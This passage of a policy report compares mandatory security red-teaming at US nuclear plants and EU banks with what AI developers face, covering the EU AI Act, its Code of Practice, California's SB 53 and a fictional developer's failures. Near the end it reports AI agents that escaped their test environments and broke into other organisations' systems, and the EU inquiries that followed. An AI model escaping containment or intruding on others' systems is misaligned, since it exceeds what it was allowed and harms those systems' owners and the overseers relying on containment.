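Keeping the two teams apart is useful for research, but Calder Reach mainly wants to find its faults. Next time, it could run the audit first and give the testers the results without telling the defenders. The testers could then try the maintenance link in the first week instead of relying on chance to find it. As with any foothold, the report should state what they had been told. Calder Reach would also need to close the forty accounts straight away, because a real intruder could use them before the exercise finished.

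## Voluntary and compulsory exercises: evidence from nuclear plants and banks

AI developers can choose whether to run security red-teaming exercises, and can stop if they dislike the results, whereas the law requires US nuclear plants and large EU banks to take part. Their experience suggests that a legal duty brings in organisations that might never volunteer and makes a programme harder to cancel. But a duty doesn't guarantee that the tests stay difficult, as a 2026 decision about the nuclear programme shows.

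### How a mock attack on a nuclear plant works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run force-on-force exercises, which are mock armed assaults, since 1991. Since 2005, section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act has required them at least once every three years. Under the same section, the exercises must simulate the official threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results, as far as it judges necessary (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*).

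The official threat, or "design basis threat", describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. A plant can't choose to face weaker attackers, whereas an AI developer that tests itself can. However, a plant that does well has shown only that it can beat the attackers described. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones.

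Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they study its defences and talk through possible attacks over a model of the site. Members of the US military's Special Operations Command help them write the scenarios, which the mock attackers turn into detailed plans. About two weeks later, the attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that a real attack would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use laser gear and blank ammunition, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

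The plant's operator knows when the attack will happen. Some staff receive the attack plan because they have to prepare instructions for the people who control the exercise. The operator can also object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the official threat. This much notice is sensible when the guards normally carry loaded weapons, but the exercise then measures how well alert guards fight. An AI developer also needs to know whether a tired night shift would notice an intruder, which this kind of exercise can't show.

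The nuclear industry supplies the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, manages one team, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In a background paper for the 2026 decision, the NRC's staff list three protections against conflicts of interest: an attacking team independent of the plant, laser gear that meets a government standard, and scenarios that the NRC writes. Inspectors and military advisers also supervise the attackers.

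### Results from 2023 to 2025

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* covers 2023, and the next edition covers 2024. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025.

| Grade | What happened | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target equipment | 33 | 34 | 30 |
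| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target before the guards stopped them | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the result, such as a mistake by those controlling the exercise | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" or compromised the whole target | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exercises graded | | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| Inspections | | 18 | 19 | 18 |

The 2025 inspections covered 17 power plants and one fuel facility (NRC 2026, covering letter). The fuel facility must also guard against theft of nuclear material, which makes it the closest of the 18 to an AI developer protecting its model weights. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

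Two ineffective exercises out of 33 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 20%. That is too wide to show that plants did worse than in 2023, when the rate was one in 35, or 3%. Over all three years, the rate was three in 106, with an interval of about 0.6% to 8%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every exercise as independent, although each plant usually has two in one inspection.

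Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, says that 5% to 10% of plants fail each year. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with none in 2020 or 2024. That averages one a year in about 18 inspections, or roughly 5% of the sites inspected, which is closer to the lower end of his range.

The public reports leave out which plants failed and why. The NRC also rated the finding from every ineffective exercise since 2018 as "Green", meaning very low security significance, so readers can't tell from the colour alone that the mock attackers won.

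### What the exercises add to security plans

The NRC's staff write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans or other programmatic documents". The background paper containing this statement accompanied a proposal to reduce inspection work, so the staff had little reason to exaggerate the value of inspections. But the statement is their judgement, and they don't say how many weaknesses were found only through exercises. They also say that exercises have revealed fewer weaknesses over time.

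One of their examples concerns guards shooting each other by mistake. After watching exercises, inspectors advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets. A plan that shows where each guard should stand may not reveal that two of them will mistake each other for attackers in the confusion.

A fall in the number of faults found can be hard to interpret, as the NRC's cybersecurity inspections show. These inspections became part of its regular programme in 2022. Inspectors made 94 findings in 32 inspections in 2023, 56 in 27 in 2024 and 41 in 26 in 2025, so the average fell from 2.9 to 1.6 per inspection. The staff believe plants now comply better. But in June 2025, the NRC told security inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed poorly, so some of the decline may have come from inspectors checking less.

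### Why Congress made the exercises compulsory

The NRC ran mock attacks for years before the law required them. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and the attackers succeeded at 27 (47%), even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did that summer.

David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal objection. After he and other dissenters took their concerns to the press, the NRC brought the programme back. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

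The NRC suspended the exercises while it reviewed its security rules, then relaunched them in November 2004. Congress wrote them into law the next year. Lyman knew Orrik and has campaigned against the industry's position for decades, so the industry might describe the events of 1998 differently.

The 2005 law bound the regulator as well as the plants. NRC managers could previously cancel the programme after embarrassing results, but now they would have to persuade Congress to change the law or find another way to comply with it. An AI developer with a voluntary programme can stop hiring testers who keep defeating its defences.

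### The move to plant-run exercises

The NRC has reduced its own exercises step by step. The last column shows the chance that at least one exercise would expose a defence that fails against one in five realistic attacks, assuming the exercises are independent trials.

| Period | Exercises the NRC runs at each plant every three years | Chance of exposing the weak defence |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2014 | 3 | 49% |
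| 2014 to 2025 | 2 | 36% |
| 2026 to 2028 | 1 | 20% |
| After 2028 | None; inspectors observe one plant-run exercise | Depends on how hard the plant makes it |

Inspectors have also observed plants' own annual exercises since 2014, so the NRC's mock attacks are not the only chance to find a fault. But after 2028, no one outside the industry will lead a mock attack.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out the commissioners' decision of April 2026. Until 2028, the NRC will keep running one exercise per inspection, but plants may take a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After that, it will observe a single exercise run by the plant. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the change will work, and the commissioners want oversight adjusted promptly if performance declines significantly. The NRC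 (2026) issued a new inspection procedure on 5 June.

The commissioners went further than their staff had recommended. King's paper proposed that the NRC run two exercises in each inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to that paper, but it didn't propose replacing the NRC's exercises with plant-run ones, so their lack of objection doesn't settle whether the final decision complies with the 2005 law.

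#### The regulator's and the industry's reasons

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the changes keep the original goals of security inspections while using about half the resources. It cites 25 years of experience, along with a 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order calling for more efficient regulation. The case for saving effort has some merit, since a force-on-force inspection took 393 hours of inspectors' time and King expected his version to take 144 to 208.

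Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, gave two more reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant staff know their buildings better than the NRC does, so involving them should make the scenarios more realistic. Dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" should end a win-or-lose mentality and let both sides concentrate on learning. King says the labels had led to disputes over how to plan the attacks.

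The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop leading exercises, let plants run them and focus on credible threats. In September, it offered a fallback in which the NRC would set the main terms and approve each scenario, and the plant would write the details. The industry also argued that removing grades would make oversight more constructive.

#### The objections

In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, with the plants' managers staging the fight while the NRC watches. He argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest that break the law Congress passed, at a time when conflict in the Middle East has increased the threat.

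The NRC replied that moving from pass-or-fail exercises to training would greatly reduce such conflicts, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. This is partly right, because a plant has less reason to rig an exercise that can't produce a bad grade. But it still has a reason to avoid finding weaknesses that would be expensive to repair. Lyman's concern is also supported by the staff's background paper, which says that none of the three protections against conflicts applies when inspectors observe a plant-run exercise.

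Groom says that the NRC will still choose the target. What else it controls may depend on the plan due in 2028. The exercise could remain demanding if the NRC also picks the route of attack and brings in an outside team. But if it watches a plant's guards fight colleagues in a scenario their manager wrote, a good result will be very weak evidence that the plant is secure.

Groom's point about realism is useful for AI developers, whose engineers know about forgotten machines and exceptions that outsiders would take months to find. But this knowledge makes an attack harder to stop only if the engineers want the attack to succeed. A developer could have an outside team carry out the attack with advice from a few engineers.

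Two less noticeable changes also affect how hard the exercises are. The industry is developing a scoring system, subject to the NRC's approval, that will limit how many of the official threat's features an attack can combine. The NRC also plans to stop acting out some tactics, such as entering through narrow openings in a security boundary, because they are difficult to simulate fairly, and will assess them through other inspections. Both changes may make the exercises fairer, but plants will also know which attacks the exercises leave out.

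A little evidence suggests that observers can find faults too. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors made 19 findings in 55 inspections built around the NRC's own exercises (0.35 per inspection) and 22 findings in 60 inspections that included plant-run exercises (0.37 per inspection). However, those 60 inspections also examined plans and training records, and the public totals don't show how serious each finding was or whether the exercise revealed it.

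### How bank testing became a duty

The Bank of England launched CBEST as a voluntary scheme in 2014, but in 2015 its Financial Policy Committee recommended that regulators ensure the most important firms completed a test. A bank could still call the test voluntary, but few would want to refuse a request from their supervisors.

In 2018 the ECB published TIBER-EU, a common testing method, and let authorities in each country decide whether to adopt it. A bank in one country might therefore face a demanding test while a similar bank across the border had none.

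The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaced that patchwork in January 2025. National and European authorities identify which financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests. Significant banks must use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for some tests. If a supplier's systems are in scope, the bank has to make sure the supplier takes part. A similar duty on AI developers would give them a strong reason to negotiate testing rights with their cloud providers and data-centre landlords.

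The ECB revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to fit the new law. The law changed the tests' legal status more than their content, because banks already had control teams, intelligence reports and official test managers under the voluntary framework.

#### Findings before and after the duty

The Bank of England's thematic reports on CBEST are probably the best public record of what these tests find. But CBEST is a UK scheme not subject to DORA, so the reports can't show what changed when testing became compulsory in the EU.

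It is also too early for much evidence from the EU. Its detailed testing rules took effect in July 2025, and a test takes more than a year, so a bank that started immediately would have finished around September 2026. Authorities would then need results from several banks before they could publish averages without exposing any one bank's weaknesses.

When the results arrive, a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Suppose ten banks volunteer and testers find an average of 20 weaknesses at each. The law then requires ten more banks to take part, and testers find an average of 40 at each. Even if the volunteers' average has fallen to 18, the average for all 20 banks will be 29. Security would appear to have worsened after the law, even though the volunteers had improved and the tests had found 400 weaknesses at banks that no one had tested before. The authorities should therefore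 report returning and new participants separately.

### What compulsion changes

| | Nuclear plants, until 2028 | Significant EU banks | AI developers at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every operating plant | Every significant bank | Developers that choose to |
| Who picks the testers | The industry manages the teams, and the NRC approves and supervises them | The bank, under official standards | The developer |
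| Notice | The plant knows the date, and some staff know the plan | The control team and board know, but the defenders don't | The developer decides |
| Scope | The NRC sets the threat and picks the target | The bank proposes it, and an authority approves it | The developer decides |
| Pressure on candour | Grades have caused disputes over scenarios | No pass or fail, but an authority sees the results | Testers may want more work from the client |
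| Disclosure | Yearly totals go to Congress and the public | The authority gets a summary and a repair plan | The developer decides |

Voluntary and compulsory exercises differ most clearly in who takes part. The nuclear plants where mock attackers won in the 1990s had good reason not to volunteer. An AI developer with weak security would have good reason not to either, so a voluntary programme may attract the companies that need it least.

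A law that requires tests can also set their scope, how much notice defenders get and how testers are chosen, but it has to specify these terms. The NRC and the EU both require tests, but the NRC gives defenders notice while the EU keeps them unaware. If a law only required AI developers to "conduct an annual red-team exercise", they could choose a friendly firm, exclude the systems that store model weights and warn the night shift about the test.

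Compulsory testing could make people more or less candid. A company that expects a bad grade may argue over every scenario, as nuclear plants have done. But a head of security who has struggled to get money from the board may welcome an official finding that the board can't ignore. The ECB's approach shows that a regulator can require a test without issuing a pass or fail. Bank testers still record whether they reached each objective, which avoids a drawback of the NRC's new policy.

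The NRC could have done the same by recording whether the attackers reached their target without attaching a penalty to the result. King acknowledges that dropping formal outcomes will mean changing the annual report to Congress. The NRC may therefore be unable to continue the table of results for 2023 to 2025, which would make it harder for Congress to notice a decline.

The public learns about an exercise only if someone has to publish the results. The NRC reports totals every year because section 170D requires it to report to Congress. DORA requires banks to share results with an authority but not with customers. An AI law could follow either model, or require developers to publish a limited statement like the one described earlier.

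### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of compulsion

In the 1990s, mock attackers beat 47% of the plants they tested. From 2023 to 2025, they won three exercises in 55 inspections, so they beat at most 5% of the sites. The 2005 law may not explain this improvement, because the NRC also assumed a larger attacking force after 2001, tested plants every three years instead of every eight, and required owners to pay for stronger defences. Fear of terrorism might have led plants to improve even without the law or these changes.

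The NRC ran the tests both before and after 2005, so comparing the two periods doesn't show what compulsory testing would achieve without an independent tester. The evidence from banks has the same limit, because they had official test managers and large security budgets before DORA, and supervisors could already press reluctant firms. Frontier AI developers may be able to match a bank's security spending, but no one supervises their security the way a central bank supervises lenders.

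In 2028 the NRC will stop leading the exercises, though plants will still have to hold them. Comparing results from before and after the change could have given better evidence of how much independence matters, but the NRC is also removing the grades needed for the comparison.

The NRC could salvage the experiment at little cost. From 2029, it could run its own exercise at a few randomly chosen plants each year and compare the outcomes with those of plant-run exercises scored under the same rules. Random choice would prevent the NRC from testing only the plants it already worried about. If the NRC's attackers won much more often, Congress would know that the plant-run exercises had become too easy. But attackers win so rarely that the comparison might take many years. If they won 5% of one kind of exercise and 15% of the other, the NRC would need about 140 of each for an 80% chance of detecting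 the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Government-led tests of AI developers

Gekker and colleagues, like Nevo, want governments to test AI developers because commercial testers can't fully imitate the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that such a programme could start with one or two volunteer companies and might become compulsory by the third year.

Their model is Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise from June 1997. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for a hostile state and attacked the Defense Department's networks without warning most of the people defending them. The team used publicly available tools, yet it got into important military systems within days. In 1998, the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks, partly because of the exercise and partly because real intrusions early that year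 had alarmed officials.

Eligible Receiver 97 is good evidence that a government team can expose weaknesses that an organisation's leaders don't expect. It is weaker evidence about compelling a private company to undergo a test, because the Defense Department could order a test of its own networks. Testing an AI developer would require the developer's consent or a law passed by Congress. Like any other tester, the agency would also need the consent of cloud providers and landlords.

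A voluntary stage would give the government and the first companies time to settle these questions. But if each exercise took as long as a European bank test, a company could complete only two exercises in the three years before the government had to decide whether to make them compulsory. Two companies are also too few to show how the rest of the industry would perform, especially if they volunteered because their security was already good.

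The government should therefore decide in advance what it wants to learn, such as whether its testers find serious weaknesses that commercial testers missed at the same company, whether the company repairs them, and whether the agency can protect the company's secrets. If the government team finds nothing new, a law could require commercial tests instead and save the agencies' time.

An intelligence agency also has a conflict of interest that a commercial firm usually doesn't. If its testers find an undisclosed flaw in widely used software, the agency may want to keep the flaw secret for its own spying. The developer could then learn that its weights are vulnerable without learning how to protect them. The terms of the exercise could require the agency to report every flaw it uses or finds. The agency would then probably not use its most valuable tools, but the developer could compensate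 by giving the testers some initial access to its systems.

### The case for staying voluntary

The best reason to wait is the shortage of skilled testers. Suppose three teams in a country can convincingly imitate OC4 attackers and each can run two exercises a year, enough to test six developers. A law requiring annual tests of twelve developers would force half of them to hire weaker teams, and some might then receive a reassuring result that their defences didn't justify. Regulators could avoid this by starting with a test every two years.

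A fixed legal standard could also go out of date. Nuclear plants change slowly, but an AI developer might replace its newest model, cluster and internal AI tools between exercises. Developers that test voluntarily can change the scope in a week. If they had to satisfy a regulator, they might keep using an approved scenario after real attackers had changed their methods. A law can reduce this problem by requiring an exercise and leaving the methods to guidance that officials update often, though the NRC's experience shows that officials can also use this flexibility to make tests easier.

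Some developers may also be more open with testers they have chosen. They can reveal a suspected weakness without worrying that a regulator will use it against them, and they can ask for a harsher test than any law would require. Foreign customers might object if a US intelligence agency had a legal right to break into the systems that hold their data, and a developer with the same concern might move sensitive work abroad.

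These arguments are strongest for developers that already test themselves seriously. They don't apply to a developer that refuses to test, and a thief could steal that developer's model instead if it is as capable as its rivals'. Voluntary testing also depends on managers continuing to pay for it when money is short or the results are bad. The government could address some of these problems without imposing a general duty to test, by making an independent exercise a condition of its AI contracts. That would still miss developers with no government customers, and the government would have to be willing to stop buying from a company whose model it wanted.

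## Legal consequences of failure

US nuclear plants and large EU banks break the law if they refuse to take part in a required exercise. AI developers face looser rules. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately, and California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. Neither law makes it an offence to fail a red-team test, but a developer can be penalised for what it does afterwards.

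### Five kinds of failure

A law could punish a developer for five different things. The examples involve Calder Reach, the imaginary developer.

| Failure | Example at Calder Reach |
|---|---|
| Not testing | It promises an exercise every year and skips two |
| Failing a test | Hired testers copy the marker file that stands in for its newest model |
| Not repairing | Six months later, the testers' route still works |
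| Misreporting | It tells a regulator that the testers never reached the file |
| Suffering a breach | A real thief copies the weights |

Failing a test is usually the least blameworthy of these failures. The testers did what Calder Reach paid them to do, no one has stolen the weights, and the company knows what to repair. A breach does far more harm, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a top-priority state operation might beat even a well-defended company. Managers choose whether to skip tests, postpone repairs or lie about results, so fines have a better chance of changing those decisions.

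One fault can lead to several failures. Suppose testers find an unprotected maintenance link in March, a manager postpones the repair, and a thief uses the link to steal the model's weights in July. If the law covered only breaches, a regulator could not act until after the theft.

### The EU's duty to protect the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. A model counts as one by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A Code of Practice helps companies comply. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's security rules said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of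 models could pass the threshold within a few years, so the rules may come to cover companies that few spies would target.

The main security duty in *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, is to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The adversarial testing that Article 55 requires is of the model, so a company could meet that requirement without finding out whether an intruder could walk into its data centre.

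One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describes in more detail what the protection should cover. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights, and using physical access controls. A developer that encrypts its weights but doesn't control who enters its server room would therefore have trouble arguing that its security is adequate.

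People can still disagree about what counts as "adequate" protection, and the result of an exercise could help settle the question. Calder Reach would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate if testers imitating a small criminal gang copied the marker file within a week. The same result would be much weaker evidence against the company if the testers imitated a leading state and started with access to a researcher's account.

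### What the Code of Practice requires

Signing the code is voluntary. Companies can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard replaces it, and those that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

Signatories first set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their defences should stop. It must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. A company that decides no state is likely to attack can therefore design its defences and tests with criminals in mind.

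The code then lists ways to check whether the defences meet the goal.

| Measure | What it should check | How much the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular outside security reviews | Whether the defences work | Needed if the company lacks the expertise itself, and then "as appropriate" |
| Frequent red-teaming | Network and physical access controls, and gaps in them | "As appropriate", with no minimum length, team size or frequency |
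| Bug bounties | Software that the public can reach | "As appropriate" |
| Periodic integrity tests of staff | Defences against insiders | No fixed interval |
| A security team that monitors alerts | Detection and response | No maximum reaction time |

The red-teaming measure covers physical access as well as networks, so a company that tests only its networks would have to explain how it checks its physical security. But "as appropriate" weakens the requirement for "frequent" testing. A developer that hires eight people for 16 weeks every year and one that hires two people for a few days each quarter could both say that they follow the code.

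A signatory can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. So even signatories aren't strictly required to run an attack exercise, though it would be hard to find a substitute that checks physical security equally well.

The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. It would stop applying to Calder Reach's model as soon as a rival released the weights of a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for weights, because few thieves would steal a model when they could download a better one, but it makes less sense for a training method that the rival doesn't know.

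#### What the AI Office gets to see

Before a company puts a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report describing its Security Goal, its defences and how they meet the goal. The report also explains how far the defences match recognised guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The company must attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

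This rule covers only reviews by independent outsiders, so a company that tests itself with its own staff has no duty to attach the results. A strict confidentiality clause in the testers' contract could also keep an outside report from the AI Office. Officials have the power to demand documents, so they can get around both problems by asking for red-team reports directly.

A failed exercise can also delay a model's launch. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, including the risk that someone steals the model. If an exercise shows that theft is easy, the company may have to improve its security and reassess the risk before launch. A company that fears this delay could schedule its exercise for just after the launch, so officials who see the test dates should compare them with the release dates.

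After a release, the company must update its report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The code gives near misses as an example. A successful mock theft by an outside team would probably qualify if the company had told the AI Office that its defences would stop such a team.

#### Reporting a real breach

The code gives a company five days to send an initial report if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

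The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company whose monitoring is too poor to notice a theft never has to report it. This is another reason for regulators to ask how quickly staff noticed the testers.

A mock theft isn't a real breach and shouldn't start the five-day limit. But testers sometimes find signs of a real intruder. The control team should agree in advance who will decide whether an intruder left them, because five days leaves little time to check whether a suspicious program belongs to the company's own testers.

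### Fines of up to 3% of turnover

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The duties had already applied for a year, during which the Commission received information from companies and talked with them about improving their practices.

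The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, or almost eight weeks' sales.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine.

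| Ground | What Calder Reach might have done |
|---|---|
| Breaking a relevant rule in the Act | Protected its weights poorly, or failed to report a serious incident |
| Ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | Left the mock theft out when officials asked for the results of its exercises |
| Failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested | Left the maintenance link open after the Commission asked for a repair |
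| Refusing access to a model for evaluation | Blocked officials from testing its newest model |

Failing an exercise isn't on the list. The result could still support a fine for poor protection, but the Commission would also have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

Under that condition, if Calder Reach ignored a testers' report that named the maintenance link, and a thief later used the link, the report would also give the Commission strong evidence of negligence. If Calder Reach had never tested, its managers could claim that nobody knew about the link. Taken alone, this would reward companies for staying ignorant. The Commission could answer that a careful company would have looked, since the code lists frequent red-teaming among its measures. The Commission has not yet decided a case that settles the question.

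The size of a fine depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A developer that closes a dangerous route in two weeks should therefore expect a smaller fine than one that leaves it open for two years. The Commission must also take account of commitments made under the code. Before fining a company, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

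### The Commission's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, which covered safety, security and training methods, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

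Official requests for information may do more than a fine to reveal what exercises a company has run. A company can say publicly "we regularly red-team our infrastructure" without giving details. If an official asks for the dates, scope and results of the last three exercises, a misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements inadequate and wanted to know about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

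In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no penalty by then, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

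Both cases concern real break-ins by the companies' own agents. They may show how strictly the Commission treats poor containment, but they won't directly settle what happens to a company that fails a planned exercise.

#### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies to the agents' break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. But a Commission official says it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

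The dispute matters for theft because a developer's most valuable model is often one it hasn't released. If the exemption is broad, a spy could steal that model from a badly defended cluster and the Commission would have no grounds to fine the developer. But Article 55 covers risks from development, and the recital calls for protecting a model throughout its life where appropriate. The Commission would therefore have a reasonable case for a fine, though a developer with hundreds of millions of euros at stake would probably contest it in court.

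### California and the rest of the United States

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to help develop workable rules.

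Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, described SB 53 in a California Senate press release as a way to turn leading developers' voluntary commitments into law. Making these commitments mandatory brings slower companies up to a common level, but it does little about a weakness the leading companies share.

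SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer:

- protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders;
- uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check its safeguards;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
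- makes sure that it follows its own procedures.

The security duty covers sabotage as well as theft, and it applies to unreleased models, a point on which the EU's rules are disputed. But it mainly requires developers to describe their security measures. A developer could write that it encrypts its model weights and limits who can read them, without hiring anyone to try to steal them. Its description of third parties' work might cover only people who test its models rather than its defences.

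Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must update the framework at least once a year and whenever they make a material change. Readers can therefore compare versions. A change from "quarterly red-teaming by an outside firm" to "periodic security assessments", for example, would call for an explanation.

Developers that break California's AI transparency law face a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). If a company promises a yearly red-team exercise in its framework and then skips it, the Attorney General can pursue it for a clear broken promise. Companies are therefore safer not making the promise, so this kind of law can discourage specific commitments. California could avoid that by requiring every framework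 to state when the last exercise took place, or that there hasn't been one.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could help expose a rigged exercise. If a manager warned the night shift about a test, for example, the staff on that shift would be the most likely to know.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A small company can already be a weak point in security if a large developer gives it access to a model.

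Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which introduces audits from 2028. An audit doesn't have to include a red-team attack unless the law or the auditor's own standards require one.

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it isn't an offence in itself. The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened inquiries into AI developers, but an inquiry isn't a finding of fault. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so the failure it is best placed to punish is misreporting. A developer that advertised regular break-in tests but had never run one would risk FTC action even if no law required the tests.

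| Failure | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not testing | No direct duty to attack the company | Frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", or a justified substitute | Possible penalty if the framework promised tests |
| Failing a test | No automatic fine, but possible evidence of poor protection | May require better security before a release | No automatic penalty |
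| Not repairing | Possible fine, especially after a request from the Commission | Defences must continue to meet the Security Goal | Possible penalty if the framework promised repairs |
| Misreporting | Fine for misleading answers to official requests | Report goes to the AI Office, normally without redactions | Possible penalty |
| Suffering a breach | Possible fine if the company was negligent | First report within five days | Report if it counts as a critical safety incident |

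### What happens to nuclear plants and banks

A nuclear plant whose guards lose a mock attack usually gets only the NRC's lowest-rated finding. However, the NRC explained in a June 2026 letter to Congress that the plant must immediately put temporary measures in place, such as extra armed guards, until it corrects the fault. These measures must provide the same level of protection as the part that failed.

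An AI regulator could copy this rule immediately. If testers get around Calder Reach's limit on outgoing data, the company could disconnect the link or put a guard on it until the new limit passes a retest. Customers might get slower service until then, which would give managers a reason to finish the repair even without a fine.

The NRC carried out 156 security inspections at power plants in 2025. These led to 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated enforcement actions, the NRC's term for its more serious cases. The letter doesn't include the reasons for those two, but they probably arose from something other than the exercises that plants lost that year, which the NRC gave its lowest significance rating.

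An EU bank can still receive the certificate for its test if the testers reach every target, but it can lose the certificate by warning its defenders about the test. An AI law should likewise leave a developer that fails an honest test better off than one that passes by cheating.

These mild consequences work partly because the authorities have other powers over plants and banks. Inspectors return to a nuclear plant repeatedly, and supervisors can press a bank that neglects to fix its security weaknesses. An AI regulator that hears from a developer once a year would have less influence, so it may need firmer deadlines.

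### Whether penalties make tests easier

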